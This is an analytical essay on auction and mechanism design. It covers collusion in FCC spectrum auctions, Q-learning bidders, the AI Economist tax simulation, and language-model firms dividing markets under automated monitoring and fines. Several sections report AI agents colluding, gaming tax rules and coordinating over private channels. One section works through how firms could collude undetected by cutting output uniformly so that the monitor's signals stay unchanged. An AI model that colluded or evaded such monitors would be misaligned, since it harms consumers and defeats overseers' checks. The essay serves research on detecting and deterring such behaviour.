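Mannesmann's message relied on the 10% rule, so banning suspicious digits would not have stopped it. Klemperer thinks governments would struggle to outlaw this sort of behaviour without cumbersome rules that also hinder honest bidders. The German auction had only two serious bidders, the same number as in the laboratory groups that learned to collude.

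### Firms that stayed away

A seller can also lose money because bidders never turn up. In 2000 six European countries auctioned licences for third-generation mobile phones. Klemperer gives the revenue per inhabitant:

| Country | Euros per person |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom and Germany | over 600 |
| Italy | 240 |
| Netherlands | 170 |
| Austria | 100 |
| Switzerland | 20 |

Part of the gap arose because investors became more sceptical about the value of the licences during the year. Klemperer thinks this explains only a fraction of it and attributes the low revenues mainly to poor auction design. The Dutch auction took place between the British and German ones. Officials and analysts were still predicting revenues of more than 400 euros per person a few days before the Italian and Swiss auctions.

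In an ascending auction, the firm that values a licence most can always outbid the others, so weaker firms have little reason to spend money on entering. In Switzerland, at least one company hired bidding consultants, learned that it had very little chance against stronger rivals, and gave up. The government also let firms combine into joint bidders at the last minute. In the week before the auction, the field shrank from nine bidders to four. There were four licences and no bidder could buy more than one, so the licences sold at the government's minimum price. The auction raised about a thirtieth as much per person as Britain and Germany had raised.

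Exit and collusion reinforced each other here. Strong firms gain more from bidding jointly when they know that no outsider will enter and compete away the benefit. A higher minimum price would have limited the damage from both.

The same thing can happen in company takeovers. When the drug maker Glaxo bid £9 billion for Wellcome in 1995, two rivals considered offering about £10 billion and £11 billion. But Wellcome was worth a little more to Glaxo than to them, and a bid would have cost tens of millions of pounds to prepare. Neither rival bid, and Glaxo bought Wellcome for £9 billion.

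Klemperer complains that auction theory mostly assumes a fixed number of bidders who do not cooperate. Many experiments also fix the number by assigning subjects to groups. Banks and colleagues describe an exception from 1992, in which Cox and Smith let experienced subjects skip the auction in return for a modest payment. Those subjects tended to bid below their own estimates of the item's value and made a profit. In earlier experiments with items of uncertain value, inexperienced subjects had tended to bid too much and lose money, a mistake known as the winner's curse. A seller who relied on those earlier experiments would have expected too much revenue, though we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the option to leave and how much from experience.

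### What laboratories had already seen

Porter and Smith (2006) reviewed the FCC's first twelve years of auctions in *FCC Spectrum Auction Design* and defended laboratory testing. In a passage quoted in Giberson's *FCC Auction Design*, they write that the strategic bidding may have surprised the FCC and some economists, but that such behaviour "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments". If they are right, the surprise came more from which experiments the designers had consulted than from a limit of laboratory testing.

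Some earlier experiments support Porter and Smith, who also co-wrote the review by Banks and colleagues. By 1988 experimenters had seen jump bidding, in which a bidder raises a price by much more than the rules require, and it appeared again in the FCC's first three auctions. In even earlier experiments, a few items sold for far less than they should have. The researchers suspected that subjects who knew each other were holding back from outbidding each other, and confirmed this in one case.

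But Kwasnica and Sherstyuk describe their results as the first systematic evidence that bidders can collude without communication in auctions this complex. They cite a 1995 survey that found no reports of outright collusion under standard laboratory procedures unless subjects could communicate. So a designer who searched the literature in 1993 would have found warnings about jump bidding, but probably little about bidders dividing up markets without communicating.

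### Repairs to the rules

The FCC first stopped bidders from coding messages in the digits of their bids. From its sixteenth auction onwards, bidders had to choose from a short menu of fixed increments instead of typing in an amount. The FCC also limited how often firms could withdraw bids, because some had made threatening bids and then withdrawn them.

The menu did not stop bidders from making threats that didn't rely on the digits of their bids. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes a 2006 auction in which T-Mobile had held the high bid on Hawaii for about sixty rounds when a smaller firm, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. T-Mobile took Hawaii back and in the same round bid on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held for almost as long. It was T-Mobile's only bid on Columbia in the auction. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next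 round and never bid on Hawaii again.

To make a threat like this, a firm has to know who outbid it. The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in the 2006 auction, but decided to publish them if the bidders' combined eligibility to bid was at least three times the amount of spectrum for sale. The ratio was 3.04, so it published the names. In its next big auction, in 2008, the FCC hid the names and posted only the highest bid on each licence after each round. Some bidders objected. MetroPCS, for example, argued that small firms need to see who else is bidding so they can reassure their lenders about what a licence is worth.

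Bajari and Yeo compared how often firms made jump bids, retaliatory bids and straightforward bids in four large auctions between 1995 and 2008. They concluded that the new rules seemed to limit tacit collusion. They acknowledge that such a comparison can establish little, because the licences and the industry also changed over those years.

In *Collusion in private value ascending price auctions*, Sherstyuk tested simpler ascending auctions in the laboratory and found that a stricter rule on raising bids did not always break up collusion. Subjects still colluded when they had enough to gain.

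Banks and colleagues warn that fixing one problem in an auction's rules can create another. In some laboratory auctions of several identical items, subjects jumped the price so high that some items went unsold. The experimenters then let the price fall back after an overshoot. This helped, but some subjects who expected the price to fall jumped even less cautiously, and the auctions took much longer. Banks and colleagues prefer to have a clock raise the price while bidders indicate only whether they are still in.

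Using a clock auction makes the real auction more like the restricted test by removing moves from the auction rather than adding them to the test. Bidders can't name prices, so they can't make jump bids or hide messages in the digits of their bids. Some collusion would still be possible, however. Cramton and Schwartz work through a clock auction of two identical items in which each of two bidders immediately cuts its demand to one item without any signal, and the auction ends at a price of zero.

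### Software that learns to bid

Online advertising auctions happen in a fraction of a second, and software often places the bids. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated auctions between two programs that used Q-learning. Each program kept a running estimate of every possible bid's long-run payoff. It usually made the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another at random. These programs are far simpler than the language models discussed in a later section, which run competing firms. The item was always worth 1 to both programs, and they could bid anything from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

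After a million auctions, the results depended heavily on the payment rule. When the winner paid the loser's bid, both programs ended up bidding 0.95. When the winner paid its own bid, the seller received an average of only 0.24. The programs kept no record of each other's bids and could not plan a punishment, so the threat of punishment cannot explain the low prices.

Banchio and Skrzypacz traced the low bids to how the programs explore. Suppose two programs both bid 0.3 until one tries 0.35 and wins every time. The other starts losing, tries other bids and eventually settles on 0.35 too. Each again wins half of the auctions but pays more than before, and each still has a high estimate of the payoff from bidding 0.3, so they tend to drift back down. When the winner pays its own bid, a program also gains by lowering that bid until it only just wins, which pulls the two towards a lower bid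 the next time they match.

The remedy here was to give bidders more information, whereas the FCC had given them less. When the simulation gave both programs the lowest bid that would have won, they could learn that 0.3 now loses to 0.35, and bids stopped drifting back. They rose almost to the competitive level. Google began giving advertisers this information when it changed its payment rule in 2019. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs that remember past bids might use the same information to collude, as human bidders can.

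In Banchio and Skrzypacz's original simulation, both programs had to make a positive bid in every auction, and they seldom reached the most profitable outcome, in which both bid 0.05. Banchio and Skrzypacz then added bids between −0.3 and 0, which amount to staying out of the auction. The programs never settled on any of these, but when the winner paid its own bid, they settled on the lowest positive bids more often than before.

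This happens because the programs bid more or less at random in the early rounds. A bid of 0.05 makes a profit about 5% of the time if the rival always takes part, but almost 30% of the time if the rival sometimes stays out, so the programs learn early that low bids can be profitable. A simulation that forces both programs to take part therefore probably makes this kind of auction look better for the seller than it would be if they could stay out, even though neither stays out in the end.

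## Tax rules designed by AI for simulated citizens

In Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, programs learned to bid under rules written by people. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) let a program learn the rules too. Working at the software company Salesforce, they built a small simulated economy in which workers learn to earn money and a "planner" learns to tax them. The planner's taxes beat a well-known formula from economics by 16%, measured on the planner's own objective. The workers found a way to cut their tax bills, but they couldn't hide income or emigrate.

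### Fifty things a worker can do

Four workers move around a grid where wood and stone appear. In the revised version that Salesforce's team published two years later, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues 2022), there are four or ten. A worker with one unit of each material can build a house, which earns 10 to 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Workers like coins, though each extra coin matters less than the last, and they dislike labour. *The AI Economist* (2021), a preprint that came out between the two, lists everything a worker can do at each step:

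| Action | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Move up, down, left or right, collecting any wood or stone there | 4 |
| Offer to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone for 0 to 10 coins | 44 |
| Build a house | 1 |
| Do nothing | 1 |

A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The workers then act, and at the end of the year the simulation collects the tax and shares it out equally. The planner and the workers both learn by trial and error. An action becomes more likely if it leads to more satisfaction for the worker, and a tax rate becomes more likely if it leads to more social welfare.

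The learning is unstable because a change in taxes alters which behaviour benefits the workers, and their new behaviour then alters which taxes work. In the 2020 version, the workers therefore practised without taxes first, and the maximum tax rate then rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

The planner's main objective was

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same wealth and 0 if one worker has everything. Compared with no taxes, the 2020 planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so their product rose by about 31%.

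### What the simulation put back

The rival formula comes from the economist Emmanuel Saez. It calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and from their elasticity, which is the percentage by which income rises when workers keep 1% more of each extra coin. The formula assumes that people respond to taxes independently of one another. In a simplified economy where that was true, the planner learned almost the same tax schedule as the formula produced. In the full 2022 game, the planner beat the formula by 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten.

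Trade between the workers accounts for much of the difference. The most skilled worker mainly builds houses and buys wood and stone from the others. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, this worker bought less, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their incomes were below that bracket. An ordinary statistical estimate of the elasticity was 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3. The formula did worse because it left out the effect of the tax on trade, which the simulation included.

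The comparison with Saez isn't quite even, since the planner trained on the exact objective used to score both methods, while the formula maximises a different one. In 2020 the formula also relied on an estimated elasticity. The 2022 version used the best-performing value instead, which may help explain why the planner's lead was smaller.

### Moving income between years

The workers also learned to alternate between years of high and low income. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. Alternating lowers the total tax when higher brackets have lower rates, as some did under both the Saez formula and the planner. Workers did not alternate under a copy of the US federal schedule, where rates rise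 with income.

Zheng and colleagues call this "tax gaming" and distinguish it from evasion, because their workers "cannot hide their income from the planner". The simulation calculates taxable income as the change in a worker's coins since the start of the year, so there is no tax return to falsify. A worker who dislikes the tax can work less, work at a different time or switch between gathering and building, but none of the fifty actions lets a worker leave the map.

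Every tax schedule in the game benefits from these omissions, so the planner's lead over Saez might survive if workers could cheat and emigrate. One reason to doubt this is that the most skilled worker handed over 46% more to the others under the planner than under the rival schedules, and so would have had more to gain by leaving. If that worker had left, the others would have lost both the transfers and their best customer. The planner's search did not penalize this risk, because its taxes were chosen to work well on people who cannot leave.

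### The trial with people, and what the designers claimed

In 2020 Salesforce's team also tried one of the planner's schedules on people. Two batches of fewer than sixty online workers each played in groups of four for real money. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. The 16% lead from the simulation did not reappear, but this doesn't measure how much the simulation overstated the planner's advantage, because people faced one fixed schedule instead of a planner that adjusted rates every year, and they couldn't trade because the researchers never found a usable enough interface. The researchers also told them not to communicate.

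Some players blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. Houses blocked movement in the original simulation too, but the simulated workers did not learn to use them this way. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains the difference, because a worker who can trade gains little from shutting out a supplier. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's inexperienced bidders likewise made little use of a move that was available to them.

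The designers wanted a way to try out policies that governments can't easily experiment with, and wrote in 2022 that their conclusions "are not meant to be applied in the real world". A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and declines to endorse its policies. But when Salesforce announced the 2022 article, it called the simulator results a "solid indication" that AI-designed policies are more effective than traditional economic methods.

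### How a missing response changes the top tax rate

We can get a rough idea of what these omissions might cost from a formula for taxing high earners. Suppose a government taxes all income above some threshold at a single rate and wants to raise as much as possible from it. Piketty and Saez (2012), in *Optimal Labor Income Taxation*, give the best rate, writing ηₘ for what is m here:

top rate = 1 / (1 + a·e + m)

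The letter a describes the distribution of top incomes. It is the average top income divided by the difference between that average and the threshold, so if top earners make three times the threshold on average, a is 1.5. The letter e is the elasticity of reported income, and m is the percentage by which the number of top earners rises when they can keep 1% more of each extra dollar.

A slightly higher rate brings in more from every dollar above the threshold, but people then report less income and some of them leave. The best rate is the one at which this gain and loss are equal. A 1% fall in a top earner's income is a fall of a% in the part above the threshold, so the formula multiplies e by a. If 1% of top earners leave, the government loses 1% of the taxable amount, so m is not multiplied by a. At a rate of t, the loss is (a·e + m) × t/(1 − t) times the gain.

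In real data, e reflects hidden income because it measures what people report, but a simulation where nobody can hide income leaves out this effect. The table uses a = 1.5 and assumes, for illustration, that hiding income would double e from 0.25 to 0.5.

| Responses that the government allows for | e | m | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning less | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| Earning less and leaving | 0.25 | 0.25 | 62% |
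| Earning less and hiding income | 0.5 | 0 | 57% |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

Piketty and Saez give a similar example, in which a is 2 and a migration elasticity of 0.5 lowers the best rate from two-thirds to a half.

The revenue forecast can be further off than the error in the tax rate suggests. Suppose a country ignores migration and raises its top rate from 50% to 73%. If the elasticities are constant and top incomes follow a Pareto distribution, as they usually do, the government expects 16% more revenue from the top bracket. If m is 0.25, it gets slightly less than before. The right rate, 62%, would have raised about 4% more than the 50% rate did.

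Some missing responses have the opposite effect and raise the best tax rate. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2014), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Incomes*, separate three ways in which high earners react to tax: working less, avoiding tax and bargaining less hard for pay. If an executive's pay rise comes at the expense of colleagues or shareholders, a tax that discourages her from bargaining for it benefits them. In Piketty and Saez's version of the formula, without migration, the best rate becomes (1 + a·b) / (1 + a·e), where b is the part of e that comes from bargaining. With b at 0.1, the 73% in the first row rises to 84%. The simulated builders couldn't bargain over what a house earned, since their skill fixed the price.

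None of this arithmetic applies directly to the AI Economist, whose planner was maximising equality times productivity and not revenue from the rich.

### How much people hide

Simulated workers can't hide income, and whether that matters depends on who else reports it. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and didn't audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

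The results appear in the abstract of the working paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. When somebody else, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported the income to the authorities, people evaded tax on 0.3% of it. When the authorities had only the taxpayer's word, the figure was 37%. About 95% of all income was of the first kind, so the evasion rate for income as a whole works out at roughly 2%. (Auditors presumably miss some hidden income, so the true figures may be higher.)

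Kleven and colleagues also found that people declared more self-reported income after being audited, and that letters threatening an audit worked better when they stated a higher chance of one happening. This suggests that people would cheat more if they could get away with it. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the study, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting of income than to honesty.

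A simulation that reads everyone's income directly is therefore a fair approximation for Danish employees, but a poor one for people who build houses and sell wood to each other for cash, as the workers in the AI Economist do.

A government can also reduce e by closing loopholes. Piketty and Saez report that every tax reform known to have produced a large short-term response did so through avoidance, such as shifting income or changing its timing. Where the tax system offered few opportunities for avoidance, the elasticity was usually below 0.25. Real taxpayers also move income between years, as the simulated workers did. In 1992, for example, American executives cashed in large amounts of stock options before the top tax rate rose.

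### How many high earners leave

The evidence on migration that Piketty and Saez review is thinner and now more than a decade old. Kleven, Landais and Saez studied professional footballers in Europe and found a migration elasticity of about 0.15 for players in their home country but about 1 for foreign players. Denmark introduced a special low tax rate for highly paid foreigners in 1991, and the number of such foreigners doubled.

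But foreigners made up a small share of top earners, so Piketty and Saez concluded that m for the whole group was probably below 0.25 in most countries. The 62% in the table would then be close to the lower limit for a government concerned only with migration. They expected m to grow as labour markets became more integrated. The value of m also depends on the size of the place that sets the tax. It is large for a town, because people can leave without changing jobs, and zero for the whole world.

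A single value of m may not be enough to design a full tax schedule. Lehmann, Simula and Trannoy (2014) added migration to the standard theory and found that the shape of the best schedule depends on how the willingness to leave changes as people's earning power rises. A planner that learns seven tax rates would need information about that change.

### Bigger simulations and language-model citizens

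Later simulations have mostly added more people and more realistic economies. *TaxAI* (2023) can handle up to 10,000 households that work and save, and these households again learned to avoid tax. Its keywords include "tax evasion behavior", but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model of this kind in which households choose only how much to consume, save and work. Households in such a model can avoid tax, but they can't file a false tax return.

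In the simulation *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play citizens with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census statistics, and respond to taxes by changing how much they work. In another simulation, *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set taxes that achieved a better social outcome than the Saez formula. More lifelike citizens aren't necessarily better at finding ways round a tax. The survey cites a warning by Tacchetti and colleagues that models trained to imitate people are unreliable when those people are strategic and expect someone to model them.

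Researchers have looked at evasion and exit separately. Simulations with fixed behavioural rules modelled tax evasion long before the AI Economist, but Zheng and colleagues point out that these simulations mostly ignored the shifting of income between years. *Stochastic compliance/evasion dynamics in tax models* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people move towards compliance as audits become more frequent or more effective. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) comes closest to modelling exit, by letting several governments learn their tax policies as they compete with one another.

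We know of no study that has trained the same AI planner with and without evasion or emigration and compared the results. We therefore infer the size of the overstatement from the top-rate formula and the field evidence. To measure it, researchers would only need to add a few actions to the existing game, such as hiding coins at the risk of a fine or leaving the map for good, and retrain both the workers and the planner.

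## Fining AI firms for dividing a market

Unlike the workers in the AI Economist, language models can play economic roles without practising first, and their training text already covers cartels and price wars. When they run simulated firms, the firms often compete less than they could. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic fines can stop this, and severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. But the researchers measured only the one form of collusion that the fines targeted.

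### Two firms and two goods

The market comes from an earlier experiment by Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*. Two firms, each run by a language model, decide every round how much to make of two goods, A and B. The price of each good depends on Q, the amount that both firms make of it:

price = 100 − Q/2

Firm 1 can make a unit of A for 40 and a unit of B for 50. Firm 2's costs are the other way round. After each round the firms see the quantities, prices and their own profits, and each writes notes for its own later use. They cannot send each other messages.

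If each firm maximises its own profit given what the other makes, it produces 46.7 units of the good it can make more cheaply and 26.7 of the other. Both prices are then 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. Under market division, each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper good and leaves the other good to its rival. Both prices rise to 70, and each firm earns 1,800 per round. Each firm still has an incentive to break this arrangement, because it could earn up to 200 more in a round by making the other good again.

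Lin and colleagues ran this market for 50 rounds with six models, and many of the models divided it. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm took over one good completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods were worth to buyers and what they paid, was 73% of its competitive level. Lin and colleagues report that firms never returned to a good after abandoning it, and suggest the firms expected retaliation. The prompt may also have encouraged division, since it told firms that making little or none of a product could be justified if this was more profitable.

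Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for retaliation by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to undercut its rival, and checking whether the rival reacts more strongly than a firm that cares only about current profit. In their pricing games, only one of nine models that had received instructions but no special training punished the undercutting. Most of the others reached cartel-like results through crude rules, such as sticking to familiar-looking prices. Their games differ from Lin's, but the results give reason to doubt that a threat of retaliation always sustains a divided market.

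### How the experiment scores collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used two measures of market division. The first, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for one good. With two firms, it is 0.5 when they split the market equally and 1 when one firm has the whole market. The second, the coefficient of variation (CV), is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two goods, divided by the mean. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both goods and 1 for a firm that makes only one.

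Competing firms also specialise a little here, because their costs differ. Under competition the HHI is 0.54 and the CV is 0.27, so the researchers measured how far each run exceeded those values. Complete division raises the HHI by 86% and the CV by 267%.

They then placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run was severe if the CV exceeded its competitive value by more than 150%, if the HHI exceeded its competitive value by more than 80%, or if the CV did so by more than 100% and the HHI by more than 50%. The tiers don't depend on prices or the firms' total output.

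### Warnings, fines and suspension

The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. The prompts included a warning that someone might monitor the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that disobeyed.

In the third condition, a program checked the market every round for four signals:

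- both firms changing their output sharply in the same direction
- the two firms' outputs staying unusually close together for several rounds
- a high HHI
- a high CV

When a firm triggered the monitor, it first received a warning, which cost nothing. If the problem continued, the program took 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort, it could suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms could work their way back to good standing. Each round, they received a notice of their own status and their rival's.

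The researchers used three models, each playing against a copy of itself or one of the others. This gave six pairings, each run 15 times in every condition.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
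| HHI above competitive value | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| CV above competitive value (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The average tier fell in all six pairings when the firms faced fines. The prohibition had no consistent effect, and when GPT-5 Mini played against itself, the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. So there is good evidence that the full system reduced market division in this game.

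It is less clear how much of this the fines caused. The notices also listed the patterns the program monitored and included advice to "diversify across commodities", which a firm could follow without caring about the fines. The written prohibition had also banned specialisation, but it gave firms no feedback on how they were doing. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback and advice.

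The threat of fines did not keep most firms from being sanctioned. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

### When a fine deters

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which collusion doesn't pay:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the probability that the monitor detects the collusion and imposes a sanction, and S is what the sanction costs the firm. Suppose a firm gains 100 by colluding and loses 200 if it is caught. The break-even probability is then 0.5. If p is 0.8, the expected loss is 160 and colluding is unprofitable, but if p is 0.3, the expected loss is 60 and the firm colludes.

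In the experimental market, dividing the market completely raises a firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round, a gain of 356. A first fine of 35% would cost the firm 630. The expected fine exceeds one round's gain if the chance of being fined is above about 56%.

The condition is too weak when enforcement takes time. The researchers define Δπ as the gain per round, but p as the chance of a sanction within a monitoring period, which can last several rounds. A firm that gains 100 a round for three rounds before it is sanctioned has gained 300, so a sanction of 200 wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. In the experiment, the first step was a warning with no penalty, and where the program acted at all, its first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average.

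The probability p also depends on how the firms collude. Like the firm in the filter example, they may be able to choose a violation that is harder to detect.

### A cartel that looks like competition

Suppose both firms start at the competitive quantities and then cut their output of every good by about 18%. Each good's price rises from 63.3 to 70, the same price as under complete market division. But market shares and the balance between goods within each firm stay the same, so the HHI and the CV don't change. The table compares this with three other outcomes, calculated from the demand formula and the firms' costs.

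| | Units of cheaper good, per firm | Units of other good, per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Complete market division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Both firms cut all output by 18% | 38.2 | 21.8 | 70 | 1,582 | 0 |
| Specialisation with high output | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

The firms in the third row make buyers pay the full monopoly price, yet the experiment would record no evidence of collusion. The monitor would probably miss it too, because its measure of how close the firms' outputs are is another ratio that doesn't change when both firms shrink by the same percentage. The monitor might notice if both firms made a large cut at once, but they could cut gradually or take turns. The extra profit is 137 per round instead of 356, but if p is close to zero, no fine is large enough to deter the firms.

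The written prohibition did forbid restricting output to raise prices. The system that could fine firms had no signal for it.

The fourth row shows the opposite error. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in Lin's original experiment often settled at roughly 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. This split would count as severe collusion in the experiment, although both goods are cheaper than under competition. Some of the severe runs without governance may therefore have done buyers little harm.

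We don't know whether any firms in the experiment switched to cutting output across the board. They would have had to find the strategy without talking, and each would have had to trust the other not to expand again. But such a switch cannot be detected if the monitor and the measure of success rely on the same signs. It could show up in average prices or consumer surplus, which Lin and colleagues did measure, and the simulation already records the prices and quantities needed to calculate them.

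### Why profits are hard to interpret

Severe collusion fell by 89% compared with no governance, but total profit fell by only 16%. The profit figures can't establish that the firms went on colluding in some less visible way.

The researchers report a "profit excess" of 26.63 without governance. This appears to be the profit from a whole run divided by the competitive profit from a single round, minus one. One of the published notices comes from round 25, so a run lasted at least that long, and two competing firms would earn about $72,200 in 25 rounds. Firms without governance therefore earned at most 11% more than competing firms would have, while perfect market division would have earned them 25% more, so governance had little collusive profit to remove.

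With monitoring and fines, average profits were at least 7% below the competitive level. Fines may account for part of this, and the researchers cite them as one reason. The program deducts fines from a firm's payoff, so the reported profits are probably net of fines. The researchers don't report how much the firms paid, but runs averaged 4.7 fines. The total per run would be about $950 at the $200 minimum. At $1,442, the size of a fine in one published notice, it would be about $6,800, or half of the $13,000 fall in profits. The rest of the fall could reflect tougher competition, suspensions or poor decisions.

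Lower profits don't guarantee lower prices either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a game in which two firms run by a small DeepSeek model set prices directly. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. When instructed to avoid collusion, the firms earned 19% of the possible collusive profit, down from 44%, but their average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. Profits fell because the model had become worse at running a firm.

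The same researchers also tried fines, set by another copy of the model acting as a "warden". The firms' share of the possible collusive profit fell only from 44% to 39%, well within the margin of error. This result may not contradict the success of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in several ways. The warden's fines were usually a few percent of profits, while the automated system in the other experiment took at least 35% of a round's profit. The warden also had to judge each case, whereas the automated system followed fixed rules. Finally, the warden experiment measured prices and profits, so a change in the form of collusion would not have counted as a success.

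### If another firm could enter

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out contracts, private information, richer strategies and the entry and exit of firms. They also warn that firms might learn to game the monitor's fixed thresholds. Most of these omissions could make the fines look better than they are, but leaving out entry could exaggerate collusion.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in a pricing game with DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives results for the prompt that led to the higher prices. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

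| | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Penalty deducted from profits, without telling the firms | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The third seller had the largest effect, even though it chose its prices at random around the old competitive level. (The last index uses a lower competitive price to account for the extra seller.) If high prices attract new sellers, a simulation with two permanent firms overstates the problem that fines have to solve. The evidence is limited, with only seven runs per condition, and Garra's third seller didn't decide whether to enter, while a real one might stay out or join the cartel.

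The hidden penalty brought prices close to the competitive level even though the firms received no advice and showed no sign of knowing that a regulator existed. Changing the payoffs can therefore work without instructions, at least when the penalty depends on the price itself.

### Giving the firms a way to talk

The two firms in the fines experiment could communicate only through the quantities they chose, much as bidders in the spectrum auctions signalled through their bids. They could more easily arrange to cut output across the board if they could discuss it. Nobody appears to have added a chat channel to this market, but researchers have tried one in other settings.

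*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers. Language models played all six roles for eight rounds and were instructed to maximise profit. They could send each other messages through a channel that the prompt compared to WhatsApp, but the prompt didn't suggest any use for it.

Sellers messaged each other to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning the best trades. Another model then read the record of each game and scored it from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. Across thirteen models, which newer ones have since replaced, the share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. When the designers stopped sellers from messaging each other, some arranged trades with buyers instead. One seller told a buyer, "I'll ask 40, you bid 64, clearing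 at 52."

These scores are a rough guide, because a buyer and a seller who agree on a price may only be bargaining. The post also doesn't report how much the messages raised prices compared with games without chat. The auction had no fines, and the post leaves testing an explicit ban on collusion to future work.

Agents that talk about colluding don't always collude. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that were supposed to cooperate, for example by dividing up software tasks. They gave two agents on a team a private channel, without hinting that the pair should favour themselves, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel.

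Across nineteen models, the private channel raised a collusion score based on the agents' messages by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. The channel had no reliable effect on whether the pair did better than their teammates (the average gain was 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19). Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but often don't choose the actions that would achieve it. Some of the talk may also have been harmless. In one example, an agent privately suggests that the pair avoid choosing the same task.

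The average may hide differences between models. The researchers ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 versions of the task, and the private channel did give the pair a significant advantage. They chose that model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result is only suggestive.

The auction and the team tasks give opposite impressions of how dangerous a communication channel is, partly because the auction results rest mainly on what the agents wrote, while the team results also include what they gained. The incentives differ too, since sellers in an auction profit directly from higher prices and members of a team share a goal. The firms in the fines experiment are more like the sellers, but we can't tell from either study how they would behave if they could talk and had to pay fines.

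Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read the private messages. This time they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, and the monitor posted any plans it found on the team's public board. The pair's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The agents had no second private channel, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would work against a pair that could hide its messages.

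## AI agents that can leave, bribe or expel one another

The firms in the fines experiment could not leave their market or bribe the program that policed them. Other simulations let language-model agents change groups, refuse a contract, vote a member out or send a private bribe. Researchers can tell what such a move does only if they also run the simulation without it, and few of these studies do so. The comparison also requires a mechanism that works without the added move, and punishment apparently doesn't work among small models.

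### Punishment when nobody can leave

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player, as in Zurich. One version added a punishment stage, in which each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Targets did not learn who had punished them, and nobody could leave. The table shows average contributions in the last round.

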